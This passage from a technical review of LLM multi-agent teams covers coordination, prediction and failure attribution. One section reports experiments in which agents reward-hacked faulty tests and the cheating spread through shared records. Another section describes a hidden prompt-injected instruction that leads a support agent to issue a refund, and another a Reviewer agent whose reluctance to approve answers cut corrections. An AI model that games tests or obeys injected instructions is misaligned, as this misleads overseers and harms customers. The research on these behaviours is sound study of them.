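The commander team hardly ever duplicated work either, but its LLM assigned scouting in only 16 of 39,077 decisions, so the defenders mostly stayed at their stations instead of looking for intruders. Intruders were out of every defender's sight 59% of the time, compared with 41% against the auction team.

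Bad connections hurt the commander team most. Ullah and colleagues found that when messages failed in bursts, its breach rate (the share of episodes in which an intruder got through) rose by 10 percentage points. With short-range radios, it rose by 18 points, and only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. The auction team's breach rate changed by no more than 5 points in any condition. Ullah and colleagues suggest that a defender that is cut off can still act on its own bids, whereas a commander has to receive reports and send orders. The size of these effects is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point rise runs from 1 to 36 points and the interval for the 10-point rise includes zero.

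When one defender misreported an intruder's position, the commander team's breach rate also rose more than the auction team's (12 points versus 5), though both intervals include zero.

The study provides less evidence about the effect of losing agents. A defender that intercepts an intruder is out of action for the rest of the episode. If it was the commander, the next defender in line takes over and plans from its own information. All three teams could lose defenders in this way, but Ullah and colleagues didn't vary the losses separately, so they can't isolate the effect. Dochkina removed agents, including the most connected ones, from teams of 32 and reports that quality recovered within one iteration. However, those agents were producing written answers and didn't have to cover a physical gap left by a lost teammate.

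The auction team also had help from a formula, written by Ullah and colleagues, that calculated each defender's bids. The LLM could only adjust those bids within narrow limits. The commander's LLM chose directly from a list of tasks, without bids to rank them. When the stronger model GPT-6.1 Sol was the commander, intruders got through in 8 of 60 episodes on the perfect network, down from 15. With false reports, the number fell from 22 to 4. Some of the commander team's poor record is therefore due to a weak model in a demanding role rather than to centralization.

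Ullah and colleagues also gave the auction team's LLMs more freedom, letting them reset the formula's weights and ignore an intruder. With the low-cost model, the breach rate rose from 15% to 53%. On a perfect network with four intruders, GPT-6.1 Sol with the same freedom let intruders through in 7 of 30 episodes, compared with 23 for the low-cost model. This is stronger evidence than Dochkina's that weaker models need more structure, because no judge has to assess whether a breach occurred. However, the simulation also made the task easier by pausing while the models answered and always giving every defender its teammates' positions.

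### The case for and against an orchestrator

An orchestrator splits a job and assigns the parts, and it can also pass results between agents and decide when the whole job is finished. The evidence differs across these functions.

The case for an orchestrator is strongest when a job has no obvious parts. Cursor's flat team had more than enough agents, but none took responsibility for a hard problem until planners were added to do so. Dividing the work well also prevents conflicts, as it did for Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams when the program assigned tasks in advance.

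A plan made at the start may be wrong. The LATTE tests compared five kinds of team, each with five agents, on data analysis, debugging and extending a software library.

| Team | Accuracy | Tokens used | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| Decentralized | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| Leader and workers | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Task graph fixed at the start | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
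| MetaGPT, a pipeline of fixed roles | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

The leader-and-workers team was slower than the decentralized team and no more accurate. LATTE was more efficient than the decentralized team, but its advantage in accuracy was not statistically significant. Its agents overwrote one another's work 4.3 times per trial, compared with 35.4 times in the decentralized team and 22.8 times in the team with a leader. The shared record of who was doing what seems to have mattered more than having a leader.

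The fixed graph and LATTE both scored 40% on the library task, where the agents knew all the required functions from the start. The fixed graph did worse than LATTE on the other two tasks, where the agents had to discover part of the work as they went. An orchestrator that can't revise its plan is therefore most useful when the tasks are known in advance. These tasks all had natural boundaries between subtasks. On short jobs, LATTE's planning stage may use more resources than it saves.

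The case against an orchestrator is strongest when every result has to pass through it. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents. On ten long software tasks, adding subagents cut Claude Code's accuracy from 72% to 50%. Many of the failed runs ended without submitting code or ran out of time, often because the main agent held back the final version while it waited. Two DeLM agents using the same model scored 88%. Mao and colleagues chose these tasks because they took a single agent a long time, so DeLM's advantage may be smaller on ordinary tasks.

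Even in DeLM, one agent makes the initial split. The first to start reserves part of the job for itself and lists complementary tasks for the others. After that, any agent can add or claim tasks. DeLM's success is good evidence against keeping a central manager throughout the work, but weaker evidence against letting one agent make the initial split.

Assigning each part of the work to an agent seems to be the function teams can most easily do without. Cursor's workers, LATTE's Workers and DeLM's agents can all pick up tasks themselves, and Ullah and colleagues' defenders divide theirs by auction. In each of the three systems with published tests, ordinary software settles competing claims to a task, so the models don't have to negotiate.

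A team of agents fixing twenty unrelated bugs may need only a shared list with one lock per bug. For a request like "add a login feature", someone has to split the work into subtasks before agents can claim them. If many of the subtasks must be done in order, or if they involve the same files, a team may be the wrong choice, and Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents instead.

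## How far can the behaviour of a language-model team be predicted?

The most time a team can save is fairly easy to work out in advance, and researchers can roughly forecast how often a team will succeed. It is harder to predict which agent will do what. Adding one sentence to an agent's instructions can make a forecast of its behaviour wrong.

### The limit on speed

Suppose one agent would need 100 minutes for a job, and 10 of those minutes go on steps that only one agent can do at a time. Five agents can share the other 90 minutes of work and finish it in 18. The job then takes 28 minutes, so the speedup is 100/28, or about 3.6. Adding more agents can't raise the speedup above 10, because the 10 minutes of sequential work remain.

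Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to estimate the benefit of extra processors, gives the speedup for any number of agents:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel, and s is the number of agents.

Mieczkowski and colleagues compared this law with the speed of their preassigned teams, in which a program had given out every task in advance. The jobs came in three versions:

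| Parallel share of the job | Amdahl's limit for five agents | Amdahl's limit for any number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.57 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

As the law predicts, extra agents helped most on the highly parallel jobs and hardly at all on the mostly sequential ones. Even on the highly parallel jobs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash teams fell clearly short of the limit. The shortfall for Claude Sonnet 4.6 teams was small and not statistically significant.

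On jobs like these, a team can exceed the limit given by Amdahl's law, because the law assumes that all the other agents wait while one does the sequential part. In the middle version, ten functions formed a chain and ten were independent. If every function takes equally long, one agent can write the chain while another writes the rest, and they finish in half the time. Their speedup is 2, while Amdahl's law predicts a maximum of 1.33 for two agents. The longest chain sets the true limit, which here is 2 however many agents join.

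Either calculation gives an upper limit on a team's speed, and a team can fall far below it. When the same models claimed their own tasks, teams were typically slower than a single agent. Adding agents to those teams increased token use but had no detectable effect on speed. On the mostly sequential jobs, teams with preassigned tasks used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent for a speedup of 1.13. A developer can therefore use the limit to reject a team that could never be fast enough, but not to promise that a team will be fast.

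### A formula for success

Predicting how often a team will succeed takes more than a list of dependencies. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, fitted a formula to 260 combinations of language model, benchmark and team type. The six benchmarks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. A single agent competed with four types of team, and all had the same computing budget:

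- **Independent.** The agents work alone, and the system simply joins their outputs together.
- **Centralized.** An orchestrator directs the agents and checks their work.
- **Decentralized.** The agents debate until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly.

The decentralized agents debated a task rather than claiming separate parts of it, so their results are only indirect evidence about teams whose agents divide the work themselves.

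On average, using a team instead of a single agent lowered the success rate by 0.3% in relative terms, but the effect varied greatly by task. Decentralized teams raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9% to 60.9%, because agents could research different aspects of a company at once. They lowered the success rate on Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, from 56.8% to 33.2%.

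The fitted formula has 20 parameters, which cover the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the success rate of a single agent, and measures of coordination such as how many messages the agents exchange. It explained 37% of the variation in success rates on combinations left out of the fitting, and 41% with a different measure of the models' ability.

Most of this predictive power has little to do with coordination. A much simpler formula, using only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%. The full formula's 37% is a negligible improvement, since its result varied by about 17 percentage points from one round of testing to the next.

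The formula was better at choosing a type of team than at predicting its score. It picked the best of the five options for 87% of the left-out combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a formula that used only the model's ability. However, those combinations came from the same six benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used to fit the formula. They report that absolute success rates are much harder to predict on a new benchmark.

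Kim and colleagues also propose as a rule of thumb that a team brings little benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 94% of 16 pairings of models and benchmarks, but the statistical term for it is no longer significant (p = 0.105) after a correction for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The finding that holds up most clearly is that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better. Office work is an exception to the rule of thumb, since decentralized teams improved slightly on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

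Findings about the best team size are also hard to apply from one setting to another. Kim and colleagues estimate that, under a fixed budget, communication leaves each agent too little capacity for its own work once a team has more than three or four agents. But in their test of larger teams, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient size for building web applications at about eight, but it measures efficiency differently, by the number of tokens used per agent. Total token use kept rising with team size, so a developer with a fixed budget might still prefer a smaller team.

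### Do roles last?

Dochkina's agents invented thousands of role names, which suggests that nobody could forecast an agent's next role from its last one. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, found much more stability in a simulated village. Its 18 agents comprised two families of six and a group of six without family ties. In each of 30 rounds, the agents discussed what their community needed, then each split its labour among three resources.

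Ji and colleagues measured "lock-in" on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. By the end, it had almost levelled off, at 0.972 when all the agents started with the same skills and at 0.985 when each group started better at a different resource.

These figures don't show that the agents specialized. The score measures how closely the proportions in two lists of numbers agree. One part of the paper compares an agent's skills with its labour, and another compares them with the goods it prefers. The labour comparison gives almost the same score to a complete generalist and a complete specialist. An agent that starts with skills of 2, 2 and 2 and always splits its time equally keeps equal skills and scores a perfect 1. If it instead spends all 30 rounds on one resource, its skills become 32, 2 and 2, and it scores 0.996.

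Skill gained through practice may explain why a division of labour persists in the simulation. Each round, an agent's skill at a resource grows by the share of its labour that it spends there, which gives it a reason to keep working on the same resource. The simulated insects whose thresholds fell with practice had a similar incentive. Lock-in remained between 0.83 and 0.98 when Ji and colleagues removed the parts of the agents that handled emotion, ethics and social identity, which fits the idea that something other than the agents' social reasoning kept it high.

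Dochkina's agents had no such incentive, because they faced a new task each time and writing one security review did not make an agent better at the next. The village also offered only three kinds of work, while Dochkina's agents could describe a role in any words. A coding agent is probably between the two, because its familiarity with a module lasts only while the code remains in its context or notes. Developers who want predictable roles could try preserving that familiarity between tasks, though neither study tested this.

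### Coordination or coincidence?

Even a stable pattern may not mean that agents are adjusting to one another. Two agents that always change direction together may be reacting to the same message. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a test to distinguish mutual adjustment from a shared reaction.

In the experiment, ten agents each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many agents there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Identical agents struggle with this task. If all ten make the same guess, the total is always a multiple of 10, so they can't reach a target of 263. They can reach it if seven guess 26 and three guess 27.

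Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that agents provide together but not separately. Suppose a lamp is lit only when two switches are in different positions. Either switch alone reveals nothing about the lamp, but the two together determine whether it is lit. In the same way, Riedl split the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next pair of guesses into four parts:

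total information = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + shared + synergy

Short records can show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each result with shuffled versions of the same data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another kept each agent's sequence of guesses but shifted the sequences in time so that they no longer lined up. If synergy is higher in the real record than in nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

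Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first had only the rules, the second gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Synergy appeared under all three, but the guesses of three agents reliably carried information about the group's next error only under the third. Riedl takes this as a sign that the agents were working as a stable, goal-directed group. Agents also differed from one another most consistently under the third set of instructions.

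This better coordination did not detectably improve results, since the three conditions had similar success rates. Higher synergy predicted success only when the agents also had more information in common. So a developer who can predict how a team will coordinate can't yet predict how well it will perform.

The test also works much better on many groups pooled together than on a single group. On a measure based on the group's total error, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence became very strong only when Riedl pooled the groups. The results come from a single guessing game, although three other large models showed similar patterns. The small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

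### What role instructions control

A developer can try to make individual agents more predictable by telling each one what to do. *Beyond Division of Labor* tested this on competition mathematics with teams of three agents: a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer. The agents had instructions for their individual roles in some teams and shared general instructions in others. If every agent gives its own final answer, the team is effectively three solvers working in sequence.

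| Model | All three gave an answer, with roles | All three gave an answer, without roles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 90% |

The role instructions therefore produced a division of labour but did not make the team's first answer more accurate. For gpt-oss-120b, the first answer was right more often without the instructions.

The roles had a larger effect on what happened after a mistake. The third agent decided when to submit an answer to an evaluator, which had the solution and replied with a verdict and, if the answer was wrong, a hint. Reviewers submitted less often. When the first answer was wrong, Gemma 4 teams with roles submitted 1.27 times on average, compared with 3.20 times for teams without roles. Teams with roles corrected 22% of these failures, compared with 61% for teams without roles.

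The Reviewer's instructions prohibited it from approving an answer immediately after a failure, but this rule accounted for only 19% of its refusals. More than half of the refusals came before the team had submitted anything. A developer reading the instructions would probably have predicted the division of labour correctly but not the Reviewer's reluctance to approve answers.

In a further run with Gemma 4, the researchers kept the role instructions but submitted the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. The share of failures that the team corrected rose from 20% to 61%. This is good evidence that the Reviewer's control over submissions had limited the team's corrections, though it comes from one run with one model. The evaluator also had the right answers, so every submission gave the team reliable help. A cautious Reviewer might be an advantage if the evaluator were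 costly or unreliable.

Some of an agent's behaviour remains unpredictable even when its instructions stay the same. Two sets of Gemma 4 teams without roles had identical instructions up to the first verdict, and the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the model's output. The two sets still received different first verdicts on 102 of 1,598 problems, or about 6%.

### How cheating spreads

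An agent's behaviour can also depend on what its teammates have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as written. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that recognized the faulty test and returned the expected wrong answer.

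Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. After a teammate warned that the test was faulty, 82% of agents cheated if the record showed that the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% if it did not show whether the cheat had passed.

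Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% at the end of three rounds when they posted warnings.

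The gap between 44% and 2% may overstate the influence of neighbours, because neighbours work on the same problem and some problems make all the agents working on them more likely to cheat. The experiments with shared records are stronger evidence of causation, because Vaid planted the records and changed one feature at a time. The choice of problem clearly matters, since the networks produced no cheats in 3,055 submissions on a second problem.

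### What tests of single agents can tell

A single-agent test is a reasonable guide to whether a model can do a task, but a poor guide to how often agents will cheat in a team. As a rough illustration, suppose 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating in the first round. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of about one cheat per round. But the chance that at least one agent cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If every agent then sees that cheat recorded as accepted, 94% may cheat in the second round. If nobody cheated in the first round, about 4% may do so. Averaged over both cases, the second round would have 10 or 11 cheats.

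This calculation is only an illustration, because the 7% and the 94% come from agents with somewhat different instructions, and agents facing the same problem may not act independently. But it shows how a developer can learn more from single-agent tests. Many of Vaid's experiments gave one agent a planted record and observed what it did. A developer can do the same with a teammate's rejected cheat, a false warning or a half-finished file to learn how an agent responds to each, much as she would measure the rates in a rate equation.

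Someone who knows how each agent responds to a given situation still has to find out how often the team will create that situation, which usually requires running the team. A single agent could find a hidden number by repeatedly halving the range, but ten agents that do this at once overshoot together. Testing how accurately a Reviewer judges answers would not show how many useful hints the team will lose because the Reviewer is cautious.

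### After a change of model or protocol

Kim and colleagues checked their formula on three models released after those used to fit it. All three had the same general-ability score, so the formula gave them the same predictions. The table shows success rates on web browsing.

| Type of team | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
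| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralized | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralized | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The predictions were off by 7.7 percentage points on average, about half the range of the actual results, which ran from 34% to 50%. The formula also ranked the hybrid team first for every model, but the hybrid team was never the best. A developer who chose it for GPT-5.2 on this basis would have got 39% when 48% was possible, and would have done better with a single agent.

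Changing the model can change behaviour even more. In Vaid's experiments, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat, and 86% did when it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Claude models are not always safer, though. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

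A small change in protocol can affect a team's behaviour as much as a new model can. Vaid's teams cheated more than lone agents even in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The cause was a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did. The sentence was true and did not explicitly encourage breaking the rules, so a developer might easily have added it without thinking to repeat Vaid's tests.

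How much testing she needs to repeat depends on what she is predicting. A limit based on the longest chain of tasks still holds after a change of model if the job divides into tasks in the same way and those tasks keep roughly the same relative lengths. She needs new measurements with the new model to predict success rates or to choose between a team and a single agent. To predict conduct, she should test again after any change to the model, the instructions or what agents can see of one another's work.

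A test that finds no cheating can still miss rare cases. If none of 84 agents cheats, the true rate of cheating could still be as high as 3.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about nine agents in a network of 256 would cheat.

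## When such a team fails, can the failure be traced to an agent?

No amount of testing will catch every failure, so developers also need a way to work out what went wrong afterwards. Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused a run to fail.

The step where a failure becomes visible is often the wrong one to fix. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, and calls the refund tool. The failure becomes visible at the tool call, which only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier.

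Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error, the one to fix, as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. To test a mistake, they imagine replacing it with a correct action, leaving the earlier steps unchanged and letting the later ones adjust.

### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 LLM teams. The teams were answering questions that required web searches and several steps of reasoning. Of the 184 traces, 126 come from teams assembled by a program and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the decisive errors. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

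GPT-4o found the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole trace at once. It found the right step most often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but its accuracy was still only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest traces, every method's step accuracy was close to zero.

The methods were more useful when applied across many failures. All of them correctly identified which Magentic-One agent made decisive errors most often. A developer could therefore use them to learn which agent to improve, even though their explanations of individual failures were unreliable.

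### Fuller traces and better methods

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures are hard to attribute partly because evidence is missing. The Who&When traces contain what the agents wrote but not the prompts and messages they read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from such a trace.

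Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, records 220 failed runs, including each step's input and output, the tool calls, and the system's configuration and code. An investigating agent built on GPT-4o could look up any of this and also had the correct answer to the original task. It identified the agent responsible for the failure in 65.9% of cases and the step responsible in 30.3%. When the researchers withheld the inputs and the configuration, these figures fell to 54% and 17%.

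They also let the investigator rerun parts of a failed run. It chose up to three suspect steps, changed the input to each to steer the agent away from the mistake, and watched the next three steps. This raised step accuracy to 33.3%. Because the reruns stopped after three steps, they tested whether the agents' immediate behaviour improved, not whether the run would have succeeded.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, the investigator found 8% of the decisive errors that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third, probably because an early mistake may have no visible effect until much later.

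Two newer methods try to follow mistakes through the trace. In *DCFA*, an LLM first lists suspicious steps and draws a graph of how steps depend on one another. It links two steps only if it judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The method then picks a suspect step from the graph and follows the links in both directions, estimating how corrections would have changed the final answer.

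In one run, a web agent returned incomplete definitions of a programming language's operators, the orchestrator passed them on, and a third agent invented a solution based on them. DCFA correctly attributed the failure to the invented solution. But DCFA uses an LLM to simulate all the corrections and doesn't rerun the team to check them. The method also needs the correct answer, and takes about 300 seconds per trace, compared with 15 for reading the whole trace at once.

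*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that traces failures without using the correct answer. The method finds the step where the failure becomes visible and traces the information used there back to its sources. It then works forward, marking where an error enters, where agents pass it on and where they correct it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. An LLM then judges which of up to four candidate steps would have made the run succeed if the agent had done it correctly.

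| Method and benchmark | Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | Outputs, with and without the correct answer | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, TraceElephant | Full trace and correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, with partial reruns | Full trace, correct answer and a working copy of the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *DCFA*, Who&When | Outputs and correct answer | – | 44.8% (short traces), 20.7% (long) |
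| Liao and colleagues, Who&When | Outputs only | 66.7% (short), 74.1% (long) | 50.0% (short), 32.8% (long) |

The DCFA figures are averages over six language models. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o. Three newer open models did worse with the same method, finding the right step in 25% to 29% of the long traces. The method's detailed instructions may suit GPT-4o particularly well, so a developer can't assume that a newer model will improve the results.

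Some of the reported gains are also small. Liao and colleagues' method beat the previous best on the long traces by 3.45 percentage points, or two traces out of 58.

Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable either. *ReCast* (2026) describes a method that learns to represent steps so that root causes are easier to distinguish. On TraceElephant, the method found the right step in 35.7% of one team's failures and 27.0% of another's, but on another benchmark, AFTraj-2K, it scored 84.1%.

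### Is there a right answer to find?

A method can score well without reading the trace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with rules such as always choosing the first step or always choosing the last. The comparison matters because Chen and colleagues found that decisive errors in two of their three systems cluster near the start. On Who&When's short traces, a random guess finds the right step 19% of the time.

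The benchmark labels may be doubtful. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 traces. All three experts marked only 16.2% of the marked steps, while 56.1% were marked by just one. Experts can disagree because they expect different strategies. One may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another may accept starting with code.

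The same experiment scored language models on how closely their ranking of suspect steps matched the experts' combined ranking. On the long traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect match. According to In and Kim's team, models had seemed poor at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

That conclusion may go too far. The experts had no rule for deciding what counted as a failure-inducing step, so they may have been answering slightly different questions. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had a rule, reached agreement of 0.64 on steps and 0.72 on agents before any discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clear definitions seem to help, though some real ambiguity remains.

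None of these benchmarks covers teams that divide their own work. A controller assembles the teams in one system, an orchestrator directs the agents in another, and the third has only one agent, so an investigator can often tell who was supposed to do what. When agents divide the work themselves, the investigator loses that information, and the definitions of the decisive error begin to conflict.

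### Three omissions and two bugs

Suppose agents A, B and C are adding a login feature. Their shared list includes a task to limit the number of password attempts, and the job fails without it. A reads the list and takes a different task, then B does the same, then C.

If agents A, B and C pass over a task in turn and the run fails because nobody did it, any of them could have saved the run by taking the task. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, which is A's. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, which is C's, because C could still have taken the task after A and B passed over it. The same answer from an attribution method could therefore be correct on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

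Chen and colleagues have a good reason for their definition. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to check facts misses it, they attribute the failure to the checker. But C was only the last agent to choose and had no special duty to take the neglected task.

Rerunning the team doesn't settle which agent caused the failure. Shah's method returns to a chosen step, lets the model decide again, and measures how often the outcome changes. If each agent has a 30% chance of taking the neglected task when it decides again, rerunning from C's choice prevents the failure in 30% of runs. Rerunning from B's choice prevents it in 51%, because both B and C decide again, and rerunning from A's prevents it in 66%. A's choice has the largest effect only because more choices follow it. Shah corrects for this by selecting the latest step at which a new decision still makes a detectable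 difference, which here is C's.

Now suppose that A and B each add a bug that would crash the login page on its own, and that B would have added its bug whatever A did. Fixing either bug leaves the other, so no single correction saves the run, and there is no decisive error under the earliest-correction rule. If nobody could have removed A's bug later, failure became inevitable as soon as A added it, so A's bug is the decisive error under the inevitability rule, even though the page would have crashed without it.

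Zhang and colleagues leave some room for interpretation, because they let later actions adjust "to ensure correctness". If those adjustments include removing B's bug, A's error becomes decisive, but only because the imagined correction also repairs B's work.

When errors jointly cause a failure, DCFA selects the error whose correction reduces the failure most. It scores the steps in order, and each step's score is the improvement from correcting it once all the earlier steps are correct. Correcting A's bug alone leaves the page broken, and correcting B's as well fixes it. B's bug therefore gets the whole score, but A's would get it if B had acted first.

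### Sharing out a failure

An investigator can avoid choosing one agent by using a graded measure. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an action's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became critical, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already critical and has a degree of 1.

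With the two bugs, the crash would depend on either one only if the other were removed first, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. With the omissions, each agent could have prevented the failure without any other change, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees here add up to 3, which is possible because they are not shares of a total.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, does divide the failure into shares. Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the standard formula for agent n in a team of N:

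φₙ = Σ [ |S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {n}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other agents, and |S| is the number of agents in S. To divide up a failure, let v(S) be the probability that the run fails when the agents in S make their original mistakes and all other agents act correctly.

In effect, the formula starts with a run that has no mistakes and puts the mistakes back one at a time, in every possible order. Each agent's share of the blame is the failure it adds on average. With the three omissions, the run fails only when the last one goes back. Each omission is last in a third of the orders, so each agent's share is 1/3. With the two bugs, the run fails as soon as the first one goes back, so each agent's share is 1/2.

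| Measure | Three omissions | Two fatal bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest correction that saves the run | A | Nobody |
| Earliest step at which failure is inevitable | C | A, if nobody could remove its bug later |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |

Both graded measures require a causal model, which describes what would have happened if the agents had acted differently. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. A model that includes only who threw gives each child a degree of 1/2. A model that also includes whose rock hit the bottle gives Billy 0. It raises Suzy's degree to 1, unless it excludes the possibility that Billy throws and misses, on the grounds that he never misses.

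The two bugs raise the same problem. If A's bug crashes the page before B's code runs, B's bug played no part in the failure. But an investigator who knows only that both bugs were in the code would give each agent half the responsibility.

The model must also specify what an agent's mistake is compared with. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that specifying which agents are kept or removed does not fully define what an investigator is trying to attribute. In the omissions example, removing A, B or C still leaves the password task undone, so a Shapley value based on removing agents gives each of them a share of zero. Each share is 1/3 only when the investigator compares each agent with one that takes the task.

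Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also takes into account what the agent knew. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. If A had assigned a 90% probability to B or C taking the password task, A's degree of blame is 0.1. C could see that no other agent was left to take it, so its degree of blame is 1. This measure seems well suited to self-organizing teams, because leaving a task to a better-placed teammate is often sensible. But an investigator would have to find out what each agent had seen and then supply the probabilities. The result would still not establish moral or legal responsibility.

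### The cost of reruns

Computing an exact Shapley value requires testing every possible set of agents or steps, and each added agent or step doubles the number of sets. Five agents form 32 sets, counting the empty one, and thirty steps form more than a billion. If the investigator reruns each set 20 times because the agents' behaviour varies, five agents require 640 reruns.

Shah reduces the computation by sampling random orders and stopping at a set limit. Even so, 100 orders of 30 steps, with 20 reruns at each step, would take 60,000 reruns. Shah tested the method on artificial cases with known answers. In one, a failure required mistakes at two steps, and the method gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, very close to the correct total of 0.91. These tests show that the arithmetic works, but they don't show that the method would work on a real team's failures. Shah also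 excludes tools with real side effects, since an investigator can't safely rerun a team that sends emails or changes a live database.

The degree of responsibility can be easier to compute when only a few mistakes are involved, as with the two bugs. In general, though, the investigator must search for the smallest set of changes that makes an action critical. Chockler and Halpern show that this search is at least as hard as the NP-hard problems that arise in task allocation.

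Tastan and colleagues use an approximation of the Shapley value that takes much less computation. It compares each agent's answer with the team's average answer, so it requires no reruns, but it measures agreement instead of causation. If four of five agents make the same mistake, the one that is right will probably get the lowest score.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) does not use Shapley values when a run fails, because a reward of zero leaves nothing useful to divide. Instead, it looks for the first harmful message. Shah avoids the zero-reward problem by dividing the probability of failure. Looking for the first harmful message takes less computation, but with the two bugs it would single out A because A acted first.

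### When agents act at the same time

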